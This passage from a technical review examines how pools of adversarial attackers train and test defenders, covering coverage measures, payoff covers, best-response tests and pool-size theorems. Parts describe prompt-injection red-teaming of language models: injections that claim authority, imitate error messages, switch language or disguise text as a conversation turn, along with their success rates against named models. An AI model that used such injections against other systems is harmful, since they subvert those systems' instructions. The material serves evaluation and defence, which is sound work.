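| Fixed total budget | 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Fixed budget per attacker | 3 | 12,000 | 36,000 |

With a fixed total budget, the defender gets as much practice against three attackers as against one, but each attacker gets a third of the training and may be weaker. If the defender turns out worse, the cause may be poorly trained attackers rather than their number. Vinitsky and colleagues held total experience constant and expected diminishing returns for this reason. With a fixed budget per attacker, each attacker gets as much training as before, but the defender gets three times as much, which might improve it by itself. Training the defender for 36,000 episodes against one attacker would show whether an improvement came from the extra training or the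 added attackers.

The unit of the budget also matters. Vinitsky and colleagues count simulator steps. They report that extra attackers added no running time because the computer processed them together, although their machines ran out of memory with eleven attackers. Pahwa and colleagues count the program changes that attackers write and a verifier tests. Each run has 2,000 changes, so each attacker in a pool of four gets 500, while a lone attacker gets all 2,000. The defenders review saved changes, so their training does not count towards the budget.

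The same number of episodes can also cover more or fewer distinct situations. Pahwa and colleagues compare a method that gives each model 500 different situations once with a method that gives it 250 situations twice. The first method was 2.4 points more accurate. They attribute this to the wider range of situations, though they acknowledge that their control does not isolate the cause.

The number of defenders may change too. Pahwa and colleagues compare one attacker and one defender with four of each, then deploy the highest-rated of the four defenders. Some of the gain could come from having four defenders to choose from. They also test four models trained without co-training, which helps separate the effect of extra models from the effect of co-training. However, a run with four attackers and one defender would test the number of attackers more directly.

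### Questions to ask of a claim that more attackers helped

- Which of the five quantities increased, and did any of the others change with it?
- How often did the defender meet each attacker? An attacker with zero probability contributes nothing, and several copies of one attack can crowd out the rest.
- Did the attackers produce different results against a varied set of defenders, or did they differ only in their weights?
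- How much training did each attacker and the defender receive, and would one attacker with the same total have done as well?
- Did the number of defenders change, and did the researchers pick the best of several for the test?
- Did every defender face the same test attackers, including some from outside its own training run?

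## How the coverage of attackers is assessed

Researchers assess which attacks a defender has practised against in four ways, because the number of attackers in the pool does not show this. They check the attackers against a list of known attack types, compare how the attackers act, compare how much the attackers harm a range of defenders, or train a new attacker against the finished defender. These methods can give different results for the same pool, because two attackers can act alike but do very different harm, or the reverse.

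### Catalogue coverage

Catalogue coverage is the share of a list of attack types that the attackers have used. In network security, the usual list is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue based on real break-ins. It distinguishes between tactics (an intruder's broad goals), techniques (actions that serve those goals) and procedures (specific ways of carrying out a technique). A simulated attacker that uses 40 of 200 listed techniques has 20% coverage.

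Companies also use ATT&CK to judge security products, by counting the techniques each one covers. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found that products covering the same technique do not always cover the same real threats. A technique can have many procedures, and a product that recognises one may miss the others. In their slides, Virkud and colleagues warn against reading 99% coverage as 99% security. The same problem affects training, where a simulated attacker that steals passwords in one way is counted as covering the whole technique, although the defender has practised against only that way.

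*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list that sorts prompt injections by how the text is built, such as by claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching to another language. Its program, AutoPI, prompts a language model to write an injection of every listed type and then revise those that fail. A type counts as covered if at least one injection of that type succeeds. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's coverage depended heavily on the level of detail.

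| Level of the list | Types covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Techniques | 31 of 34 | 91% |
| Sub-techniques | 78 of 132 | 59% |

All three rows describe the same attacks. Counting attempts instead of successes would have given about 100% at every level, because AutoPI tries everything on the list if nothing succeeds.

Counting successes also has a drawback, because the result depends partly on the defender. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, AutoPI covered only nine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis used fewer scenarios and a stricter labelling rule in that test, but AutoPI also broke only six of the 97 scenarios, which left few successes to count. Low coverage can therefore mean that an attacker tried few techniques or that the defender resisted most of them.

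An attacker with higher coverage can still be weaker. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Climbing the Hill covered 21 techniques to AutoPI's 31 but broke about twice as many scenarios. Over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. A defender trained on Climbing the Hill's attacks would practise mostly against one very effective approach, while AutoPI would provide more variety. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on either set of attacks, so their comparison does not show which is better for training.

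AutoPI's coverage score also somewhat overstates its lead. An attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique, so Damianakis and Psounis repeated the count with 98 successes per attacker. AutoPI then averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, its closest rival, and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI also searches the same list of techniques that is used to score coverage, so they measured differences between the texts without using the list. PIMiner equalled AutoPI on one version of this measure and beat it on the other. AutoPI led on both only after they removed the scenarios that a standard injection could already break.

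The argument for catalogue coverage is that an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios a defender survives when the best available attacker may use only class c. If 𝒞 is the full list of classes and S is the part of it included in a test, then

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \ \ge\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c.$$

Suppose a defender survives 90% of scenarios when the attacker claims authority, 80% when it uses role play and 30% when it writes in another language. In a test without the third class of attack, the defender's worst result would be 80%.

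Attackers that cover every class can still miss attacks if they search each class shallowly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios against an attacker with 150 attempts and a free choice of technique. It survived only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, which disguises injected text as a separate turn in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection but did not find all the attacks that technique made possible.

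### Behavioural diversity

Behavioural diversity is the distance between attackers' actions. In a robot simulator, a researcher can put two attackers in the same situations and average the difference between the forces they choose. For attacks made of text, one method counts shared sequences of words. Another uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e_i is the embedding of attack i, the average distance between n attacks is

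$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so identical attacks have a distance of 0.

An attacker can raise such a score without finding a new kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier research in which attackers did so by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant openings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares attacks by their intended harm and style. It uses a quality-diversity archive, a grid in which each cell holds the best attack of one kind found so far.

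The usual way to fill the grid is an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It picks an attack from the grid, alters it, tries the new version on the target and assigns that version to a cell. If the cell is empty or holds a weaker attack, the new version goes in. Each attack competes only with others of its own kind, so a very effective role-play prompt cannot displace a weaker prompt written in slang. By contrast, a search that only maximises harm can keep selecting a single family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

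Rainbow Teaming brought these archives to language models in 2024. It searched for prompts that make a chat model give harmful answers, using a grid with one axis for the category of harm and one for the style of attack. Wang and colleagues keep those axes, with 14 categories of harm, but use the archive to train several specialised attackers instead of only collecting prompts. They report improvements of about 28% in coverage and 26% in QD-score over earlier methods.

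Coverage here is the number of filled cells divided by the number of all cells, and the QD-score is usually the sum of the scores in the filled cells. Either figure can mislead without the other. Take two archives with four cells each and scores between 0 and 1:

| Archive | Scores in its cells | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, empty, empty | 50% | 1.8 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 100% | 1.8 |

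Two strong attacks can have the same QD-score as four mediocre ones, and a comparison by coverage alone would favour archive Y even if none of its attacks worked reliably.

The grid's designer decides which differences count. If a model fails for the same reason in two cells, the archive counts one weakness twice, and it doesn't count a kind of attack that has no cell of its own. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by the attack's strategy and encoding, which makes the results easier for people to sort but narrows the search. *Incremental Speciation* groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid, so unplanned groups can form, but the grouping again depends on wording.

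Policies that output numbers rather than text need another method. Lanier and colleagues describe a behavioural fingerprint, for which they choose a fixed set of test states ξ₁ to ξ_P and record the action μ_π(ξ_p) that policy π would take in each. The fingerprint consists of the mean and the standard deviation of these actions:

$$\varphi(\pi)=\left[\operatorname{mean}_p\,\mu_\pi(\xi_p),\ \operatorname{std}_p\,\mu_\pi(\xi_p)\right].$$

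The fingerprint takes little computation because it requires no simulated episodes, but it discards a lot of information by keeping only the mean and standard deviation of an attacker's actions. Suppose an action is a push of +1 or −1 and there are four test states. One attacker pushes +1, +1, −1, −1 and another pushes −1, −1, +1, +1. They act oppositely in every state, but both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their fingerprints are identical. Recording all four actions would distinguish these two attackers, but not two that differ only in states outside the test set.

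Lanier and colleagues point out that two policies with the same fingerprint (a summary of the policy) can differ by any amount in payoff. Their method uses fingerprints to predict the results of pairings it has not simulated, so it also simulates some pairings at random in case the predictions are wrong.

### Payoff coverage

Payoff coverage compares attackers by how much they harm each defender, regardless of what the attackers do. A pool has good payoff coverage if every possible attacker harms defenders about as much as some attacker in the pool does.

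A cross-play table shows how this differs from behavioural diversity. Suppose three attackers try to reach a company's server. Attacker A guesses an employee's password, attacker B steals it with a fraudulent email, and attacker C uses a flaw in the server's software. The scores, invented for illustration, are the defenders' average returns out of 10.

| Attacker | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Actions that differ from A's |
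|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guesses the password | 8 | 3 | 6 | – |
| B: steals it by email | 8 | 3 | 6 | 90% |
| C: uses a software flaw | 2 | 7 | 6 | 40% |

Attackers A and B take different actions nine times out of ten, so adding B to a pool that contains only A greatly increases its behavioural diversity. But all three defenders respond only after the intruder has logged in, so how the intruder got the password makes no difference to them. Attacker B therefore adds no payoff coverage. Attacker C acts more like A but has a very different effect on defenders 1 and 2.

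The choice of attackers affects which defender looks best. With attackers A and B in the pool, defender 1 has the highest average, 8, but it scores only 2 against C. With A and C, defender 3 has the highest average, 6, while defenders 1 and 2 both average 5. Defender 3 also has the best worst-case score of the three.

Dong and colleagues state this idea precisely. With h(θ, ω) again standing for the average return of defender θ against attacker ω, the distance between two attackers is the largest difference they make to any defender:

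$$d(\omega,\omega')=\sup_{\theta}\left|h(\theta,\omega)-h(\theta,\omega')\right|.$$

The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the value approached if there is no largest one. A pool ω₁, …, ω_n is an ε-cover of the set Ω of all permitted attackers if

$$\text{for every }\omega\in\Omega\text{ there is an }i\text{ such that } d(\omega,\omega_i)\le\varepsilon.$$

A pool of attackers is an ε-cover if, for any possible attacker, some member of the pool gives every defender the same score to within ε. If the table contains every possible attacker and defender, the distance between A and B is 0, and the distance between A and C is 6, the largest of their score differences (6, 4 and 0). With ε = 1, A and C form an ε-cover, but A and B do not.

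Dong and colleagues also define an ε-packing, a set in which any two attackers are more than ε apart. A pool that is both a packing and a cover is an ε-net, which leaves no large gaps and contains no near-duplicates. Attackers A and C form an ε-net for ε = 1. If B were added, the pool would still be a cover but would no longer be a packing.

In practice, nobody can list every attacker and defender. Testing a limited number of defenders can't prove that two attackers are alike, because a single untested defender could show that they differ. Suppose a fourth defender, which deletes suspicious emails, scores 3 against A and 9 against B. The distance between A and B is then at least 6, so the attacker that looked redundant is worth adding. For this reason, Dong and colleagues consider it intractable to construct an ε-packing directly. Instead of choosing a fixed set of attackers, their method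 lets the attackers learn.

A large difference in payoffs can also come from a useless attacker. An attacker that does nothing would give each defender in the table a score of 10, which puts it at a distance of 7 from A, further away than C. A method that rewards unusual payoffs would therefore rank it above C. Yao, Liu and colleagues warn in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) that such rewards can encourage a player to lose on purpose. They prove that widening the range of payoffs that a pool's mixtures can produce is neither necessary nor sufficient for making the pool less exploitable. One reason is that this range depends on which opponents the researcher chose for the table, whereas exploitability is measured against the worst possible opponent.

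An ε-cover avoids that dependence by accounting for all defenders, but it is stricter than worst-case protection requires, because even harmless attackers need a close match in the pool. A pool is enough to estimate a defender's worst result if it always contains an attacker that harms that defender nearly as much as the most harmful one possible.

### The best-response test

The best-response test is a direct search for that most harmful attacker. Evaluators train a new attacker against the finished defender and report how far the defender's score falls. Because an attacker may settle on a poor method of attack, careful evaluators train several from different starting weights. They also measure the damage in fresh episodes, since the attacker that looked strongest during the search may partly have been lucky.

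In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) set up such a test in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network. They chose a team of five defenders that they describe as the strongest published for this simulator. Their attacker combines a frozen language model with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The language model chooses a target and an ATT&CK tactic, and the controller carries out the steps.

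The controller's reward includes the negative of the defenders' reward, plus bonuses such as 5 points for gaining user access to a machine and 1 point for following the language model's plan. These bonuses help the controller learn long attacks, but because of them its total reward does not measure damage. A best-response test should therefore report the defender's own loss.

A successful test is clear evidence of a gap in the pool. Suppose a defender scores at least 6 against every attacker in its pool and 1 against a new attacker. Every member of the pool is then at least 5 points away from the new attacker, so the pool can't be an ε-cover for any ε below 5. The test does not show why the gap arose. The training attackers may have been too similar, or they may have stopped learning too early.

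An unsuccessful test is harder to interpret. If V is the value of the game and ω̂ is the most harmful attacker that the search found, then

$$V-h(\theta,\hat{\omega})\ \le\ V-\min_{\omega}h(\theta,\omega).$$

The right-hand side is the defender's exploitability, and the left-hand side is the test's estimate of it. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be equal or lower. In the earlier wind game, V is 0.5 and the robot that leans into a north wind has an exploitability of 1.5. Suppose the worst wind the search finds changes direction halfway through the walk and limits the robot to a score of 0. The estimate would be 0.5, a third of the true exploitability. If the search found only the north wind, the robot would score 1 and appear to have no weakness.

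The result therefore depends on how hard the researcher searched. One version of AutoPI starts with a standard injection and keeps revising it. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the first attempt broke 10.4% of the scenarios, and up to 601 attempts broke 68.2%. Reusing attacks that worked elsewhere is an even weaker test. Damianakis and Psounis added one of three defences to the model and replayed successful injections unchanged. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again. Damianakis and Psounis treat these figures as lower bounds because the attacker could not adapt.

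Some exploitability figures come from comparing policies in a fixed pool, without training a new attacker. Lanier and colleagues do this for their two network simulators because they cannot calculate the equilibrium of the full game. A figure of zero would mean that neither side could gain by switching to another policy in the pool, but a newly trained attacker might still do better.

### Why training reward cannot measure coverage

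The defender's score during training is not good evidence of its robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that a high score may mean that the attacker is weak, and a low score may mean that the defender is weak rather than that the attacker is strong.

The cross-play table contains examples of both. If defender 1 trained only with attacker A and defender 3 only with attacker C, their final training scores would be 8 and 6. Defender 1 would look better, but it scores only 2 against C, while defender 3 scores 6 against every attacker. Defender 2 would look poor with a score of 3 after training with A, but it does better than the others against C. Changes in the score are just as ambiguous. The score can rise because the defender has learned something or because the attacker has forgotten something, and it can stay level while both improve.

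One remedy is to divide the opponents, or the test conditions, into three sets. The researcher trains the defender on the first set, uses the second to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keeps the third for the final test. Vinitsky and colleagues chose their settings on the first round of mass and friction tests and kept the eight new combinations for the end. A researcher can divide attackers in the same way, as long as the test attackers influence neither the training nor the choice of settings.

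Separating the scenarios an attacker has already seen from new ones also matters when comparing attackers. On IPI Arena, a set of 41 prompt-injection scenarios, PIMiner broke 16 and AutoPI broke 14. PIMiner had built its collection of strategies on 20 of those scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke ten and PIMiner nine. These differences are too small to rank the two, but the overall count favours PIMiner, which had already seen part of the test.

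A frozen reference opponent keeps one side of the comparison constant. Damianakis and Psounis use the same language model to write AutoPI's injections for every target, so that differences in the results reflect the targets' robustness and not the attacker's strength. Evaluators can also measure attackers against a fixed defender. Kunz and colleagues tested a low-scoring attacker against an undefended network and found that it had simply failed to learn. A reference opponent is useful for comparisons over time, but it shows only how well a system handles that opponent's methods.

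An outside attacker, built by other people or with another method, can reveal weaknesses that the training attackers all tend to miss. AutoPI broke 14 IPI Arena scenarios, including two that neither PIMiner nor Climbing the Hill had broken, although both of those attackers broke more scenarios in total. An outside attacker can therefore be worth including even if it isn't the strongest available.

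An attack success rate may also be low because the defender is unable to carry out the harmful task, not because it resists the attack. To check this, Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen3.6-35B each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request 50 times. They used the share of tasks the model completed at least once as a rough upper limit on the success rate an attacker could reach.

### Attacks that the simulator leaves out

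Every test in a simulator covers only the actions the simulator allows. For example, the attackers in Vinitsky and colleagues' work cannot make the robot's body heavier, so even a perfect best-response search among them could give an exploitability of zero for a robot that falls over when it carries a load. An ε-cover has the same limit, because Ω contains only permitted attackers.

Simulated networks simplify both attack and defence. Shaikh and colleagues note that CyberBattleSim, the simulator that Kunz and colleagues used, represents a network so abstractly that its defensive responses are not very realistic. AutoPI writes readable text and inserts it where the benchmark allows, so its tests do not cover altered images, better choices of where or when to insert the text, or the meaningless strings that some optimisation programs find.

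A catalogue based on real attacks can help expose these omissions because it may list techniques that the simulator cannot run. If a simulator can run 120 of 200 listed techniques and the attackers use 90 of them, they cover 75% of the techniques it can run but only 45% of the list. Reporting both figures would show how much of the gap more training could close and how much would require a different simulator. Neither figure accounts for attacks missing from the catalogue.

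## Whether more attackers should help in theory

The argument for training against more attackers assumes that more attackers cover more of the possible attacks, that the defender learns to resist all of them, and that its resistance carries over to attackers it didn't train against. Each assumption holds under well-defined conditions, but real training often fails to meet them. An extra attacker may then fail to help the defender or even make it worse.

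### How many attackers cover the attacks

Dong and colleagues prove two theorems about the gap between a defender's worst return against a pool of frozen attackers and its worst return against any permitted attacker.

Theorem 1 concerns a pool of attackers that is an ε-packing, meaning that any two of them differ by more than ε in their effect on some defender. The packing is maximal if no other permitted attacker can be added without coming within ε of a member. Every permitted attacker is then within ε of some member, which makes the pool an ε-cover as well. For any defender, the most harmful attacker in the pool therefore brings the return to within ε of the lowest value any permitted attacker could cause.

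That part of the theorem is sound, but the claim about the pool's size is not. If no two permitted attackers are more than r_max apart, Theorem 1 puts the number m of attackers in a maximal packing at

$$m\ \ge\ \left\lceil \frac{r_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil .$$

Dong and colleagues conclude that about 1/ε attackers are enough, which they consider a modest number. But the inequality gives a lower bound on m, and proving that 1/ε attackers suffice would require an upper bound.

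The inequality also does not always hold. Suppose the attacker in the earlier wind game can produce only a steady north or south wind. These two attackers are a distance of 2 apart, because a robot that leans into the north wind scores 1 against one and −1 against the other. With ε = 0.1, the inequality requires at least 20 attackers, but only two exist, and they form a maximal packing.

The number of attackers needed for an ε-cover depends on how many ways attackers can differ. Suppose an attacker chooses a force between 0 and 1 for each of ten joints, and each of ten defenders loses return only in proportion to the force on its own weak joint. With ε = 0.1, a cover needs five levels of force for each joint, or 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 attackers, far more than 1/ε = 10. Finding each defender's worst result takes only one attacker, which pushes every joint at full force, or ten attackers if the rules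 allow a push on only one joint at a time.

Theorem 2 replaces the carefully spaced pool with a random one. The designer draws m attackers independently from a distribution σ and wants one of them to come within ε of the most harmful attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. Dong and colleagues make two assumptions. The defender's return changes by at most L_φ times the distance between two attackers' network weights, and σ gives a probability of at least L_σ r to the attackers within a distance r of the most harmful one. An attacker within ε/L_φ of the worst is therefore harmful enough, and each draw finds one with probability at least (L_σ/L_φ)ε. All m draws miss with probability at most (1 − (L_σ/L_φ)ε)^m, which is no more than δ if

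$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-\frac{L_\sigma}{L_\phi}\,\varepsilon\right)} .$$

The theorem states the inequality correctly, but it is backwards at the end of the printed proof, which divides by a negative logarithm without reversing the inequality sign. With δ = 0.05 and L_σ/L_φ = 1, the pool needs 29 attackers for ε = 0.1 and 299 for ε = 0.01.

These numbers are small because σ is assumed to make the probability of drawing an attacker within a given distance of the worst one shrink only in proportion to that distance. That assumption is reasonable if attackers differ in one respect, such as the strength of a push. If they differ in d respects and draws from σ are spread evenly, the probability shrinks as the distance to the power d. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, assuming each draw succeeds with probability ε^d.

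| Ways attackers differ (d) | Chance per draw | Attackers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | about 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Dong and colleagues list networks with three layers of 256 units, which have more than 131,000 weights. Many settings of these weights produce nearly the same behaviour, so the relevant d is much smaller than 131,000, but nobody knows how small.

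Theorem 2 also applies to one fixed defender, whereas a defender in training adapts to the pool it faces. The designer can extend the same 95% guarantee to a million defenders at once by dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. This increases the pool only from 29 attackers to 160, provided that σ is dense enough around each defender's worst attacker. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such a distribution is often hard to construct, which is one reason their method trains its attackers instead of drawing them at random.

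### Why ideal attackers make the number irrelevant

Once the attackers can learn, a different result applies. Lemma 3 in Dong and colleagues' paper compares one learning attacker with a pool of m, where only the most harmful member counts:

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m}\ \min_{i}\ h(\theta,\omega_i)\;=\;\min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega).$$

As before, h(θ, ω) is the average return of defender θ against attacker ω. If training always found the most harmful attacker, one learner would be enough and the other m − 1 would add nothing. The best defender is therefore the same for every pool size. Dong and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a pool must come from the optimisation process, not from the solution it aims for.

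The same is true of the averaged objective that Vinitsky and colleagues use. Each attacker affects only its own term in the average, so the minimum can move inside the sum:

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(\theta,\omega_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\omega_i}h(\theta,\omega_i)=\min_{\omega}h(\theta,\omega).$$

If the robot leans north in the wind game, every ideal attacker chooses a south wind, so the robot averages −1 whether it faces one attacker or a hundred. Walking carefully earns 0.5 and is the best choice, however many attackers there are. If a pool of attackers produces a better defender in practice, it must be because real attackers and defenders learn imperfectly.

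### How a pool could improve imperfect learning

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compelling theory of why their pools helped. They suggest that a larger pool may be more likely to contain a strong attacker, or that it may approximate a mixed strategy that a single attacker's network cannot represent.

The first explanation is that each added attacker is another chance to find a serious weakness in the defender, which is difficult to do. If each attacker has a 30% chance of finding one and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% with three attackers and 83% with five. In practice, the attempts are not fully independent, because all the attackers train against the same defender with the same algorithm.

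The mixed-strategy explanation depends on the earlier point that adding noise at each step is a poor substitute for a mixture of strategies. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a defender can counteract an attacker with little noise, while a defender facing an attacker with a lot of noise learns that the wind cancels out. Over 100 steps, a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to a push of 100. If the direction is random at each step, the total is typically about 10 either way. A robot trained in the random wind has never practised against a strong, steady one, whereas a pool with a north attacker and a south attacker gives it practice against steady wind in both directions.

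This seems to conflict with the result that a single ideal attacker is enough, but the two cases differ in who moves second. In the max-min objective, the attacker responds to a defender it already knows. Lipton and Young note in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that the player who moves second never needs to mix, because some pure strategy is always a best response. In training, however, the algorithm updates the defender using episodes against the current attackers, so the defender moves second. The attackers then need a mixture because the defender adapts to them, as a robot trained against a single wind learns to lean into it.

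A pool of learning attackers may not stay mixed, and it helps only if its members don't all react in the same way at the same time. Suppose five attackers each produce one wind and the robot always learns its best response to the pool. It walks carefully if the winds are split three to two, and leans into the wind if four or five come from the same direction. If four come from the north, the robot leans north, and each of those four attackers would do better by switching to the south. If one switches, the split becomes three to two, the robot walks carefully, and no attacker has a reason to change. If all four switch at once, every wind comes from the south, the robot leans south, and the pool cycles as a single attacker would.

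Training against even a perfect mixture of attackers doesn't guarantee a robust defender. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a best response to an opponent who plays each shape a third of the time, because every strategy averages 0 against that opponent. But an opponent who always plays paper beats it every time. In games like this, a robust defender needs a mixed strategy, and a single network that cannot represent one cannot learn one from any pool of attackers.

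Lipton and Young's main theorem gives a number of attackers that is always enough to imitate the best mixed strategy. Suppose the opponent has c pure strategies and the payoffs have a range of 1. Then some collection of k pure strategies, drawn with equal probability, comes within ε of the optimal mixture's guarantee whenever

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln c}{2\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

Their proof draws k strategies at random from the optimal mixture. The chance that any given opponent does at least ε better than the optimal mixture would allow is at most e^(−2kε²). Once k is large enough, the expected number of such opponents is less than one, so at least one possible draw has none. The same strategy can be drawn more than once, so choosing with equal probability from the collection can reproduce unequal probabilities. For example, three north winds and one south wind reproduce a mixture of 75% and 25%.

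The pool size given by the formula depends on the number of possible defenders, not the number of possible attackers. With ε = 0.1, 346 attackers are enough for 1,000 possible defenders, and 691 for a million. But if every setting of a network's weights counts as a separate defender, the formula gives about 145 million attackers for a network with 131,000 weights of 32 bits each. The formula also often gives far more attackers than necessary. For the three ways of walking in the wind game, it gives 55, although two are enough. The theorem shows only that a suitable pool exists. Finding one by the method of the proof requires already knowing the optimal mixture, which training was supposed to discover.

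An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a single attacker with the random input that Vinitsky and colleagues suggest. This attacker should do about as well as the pool if the pool helps because it represents a mixture, but should gain little if the pool helps because it searches repeatedly. In the second case, training several attackers and using only the strongest should give most of the benefit.

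### Less training for each attacker

Extra attackers can also make learning worse, because each gets less training when the total is fixed. With 1,000 episodes, five attackers get 200 each and eleven get about 91 each. Vinitsky and colleagues expected the defender to exploit the mistakes of these undertrained attackers instead of learning to resist good attacks, although they did not show that this caused the diminishing returns. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behaviour through fictitious play, describes the same problem in pools that grow by adding best responses. When computing time is limited, training for each best response has to stop early, so the pool fills with undertrained policies.

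A larger pool is more likely to contain a dangerous attack, but it also gives the defender less practice against that attack. If one attacker in five has discovered it, the defender meets it in 200 of its 1,000 episodes. If one in eleven has, the defender meets it in about 91.

Pahwa and colleagues describe a way to recover part of the loss. A learning algorithm judges an episode by comparing its return with a baseline, and a baseline that ignores how difficult the situation was adds noise. They place m attackers in the same situation and use the average return of the other m − 1 as each attacker's baseline. If σ² is the variance with an ordinary baseline and ρ is the correlation between attackers' returns in the same situation, the new variance is

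$$\sigma^{2}(1-\rho)\,\frac{m}{m-1},$$

which is lower than σ² when ρ exceeds 1/m. With four attackers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third, so each episode gives the attacker a more reliable signal. One attacker could get the same benefit by playing four episodes in the same situation, though, and it would keep all four for its own training. The method makes a pool less wasteful without making it better than a single attacker.

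### Duplicates and averages

Even a few duplicate attackers can outweigh other attacks, as the north winds did in the earlier pool of nine north winds and one south wind. Against four frozen north attackers and one south attacker, a robot that leans north averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while one that walks carefully averages 0.5. The robot therefore learns to lean north, so the three redundant attackers lower its worst-case score from 0.5 to −1.

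Averages also become less informative as the pool grows, even without duplicates. If the highest possible return is 1 and a defender averages v against n attackers, the lowest value that its worst return could take is

$$n v-(n-1),$$

which happens when it scores 1 against all the others. An average of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.7 against every one of three attackers, but only 0 against every one of ten. With twenty attackers, the same average is compatible with a return of −1 against one of them. A defender can thus keep the same training score while the pool grows and its worst weakness gets worse.

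*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes this problem in testing. The paper tests five agents against 432 configurations of one learned attack and sorts each agent's returns from lowest to highest. An agent that does well on average may still fail catastrophically against a few configurations, so the paper counts the agent with no such failures as the most robust.

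### Over-caution and the worst k attackers

A designer could instead train the defender only against the most harmful attacker in the pool, but this can make the defender too cautious, as in the earlier helicopter example. If the designer's limits allow attacks that could not happen in reality, a larger pool is more likely to include one.

Dong and colleagues propose a compromise that averages the defender's return over the k attackers that currently harm it most. Setting k = 1 gives the worst case within the pool, and k = m gives the averaged objective. Their experiments use k = 3 and m = 10. Their objective is then close to the conditional value at risk that Pinto and colleagues had in mind, but uses the worst 30% of attackers instead of the worst 30% of returns. Vinitsky and colleagues had also suggested training on a subset of the strongest attackers.

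Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Run the defender against all m attackers and rank them by the defender's return.
2. Update the k most harmful attackers and leave the others unchanged.
3. Run all m attackers again and make a new ranking.
4. Train the defender on episodes against the k most harmful attackers in the new ranking.

In the wind game with four north winds and one south wind, the choice of k determines what the robot learns.

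| Attackers counted (k) | Lean into a north wind | Walk carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When k is 3 or less, the duplicates can no longer outweigh the south wind, and the robot learns to walk carefully. The largest safe k depends on how many duplicates are in the pool, which the designer usually doesn't know.

A second example shows how the method can reduce over-caution. Suppose the pool contains one north wind, one south wind and one storm that could never occur, and the robot may also crouch. The scores are again invented.

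| | North wind | South wind | Storm | Worst score | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lean into a north wind** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Walk carefully** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| **Crouch** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training against only the worst attacker makes the robot crouch, which cuts its score in real winds from 0.5 to 0.1, while training against the worst two makes it walk carefully.

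This remedy works only if the attackers are imperfect. If another attacker also discovers the storm, the worst two scores for careful walking are both −0.2 and the robot crouches again. By the argument behind Lemma 3, ideal optimisation would lead all k attackers to the most harmful permitted attack, and their average would equal the worst case. Dong and colleagues' method can therefore reduce over-caution while the attackers differ, but tighter limits on what attackers may do would address the cause of over-caution.

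The method also takes more compute as the pool grows. Only k attackers train in each round, but the defender has to play all m twice to produce the rankings. If each ranking uses few episodes, chance may decide which attackers count as the worst.

### Costs of a growing pool

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which grows a pool by adding best responses, can avoid averaging over duplicates because it solves for a mixture of attackers. However, its payoff table has n_D × n_A entries for n_D defenders and n_A attackers. Ten policies on each side need 100 entries, and fifty need 2,500. Adding a fifty-first policy to each side requires another 101.

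Lanier and colleagues report that in network defence this table is the bottleneck, since solving the resulting game takes only milliseconds. They also prove that many of the entries don't matter. If the defender's equilibrium mixture uses s_D policies and the attacker's uses s_A, it is enough to simulate every policy against the opponent's equilibrium policies, which takes

$$n_D s_A+n_A s_D-s_D s_A$$

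entries. With fifty policies on each side and five in each mixture, that is 475 entries instead of 2,500. The difficulty is that the mixture is unknown until someone has solved the game, so their method has to estimate which entries will matter as it goes along.

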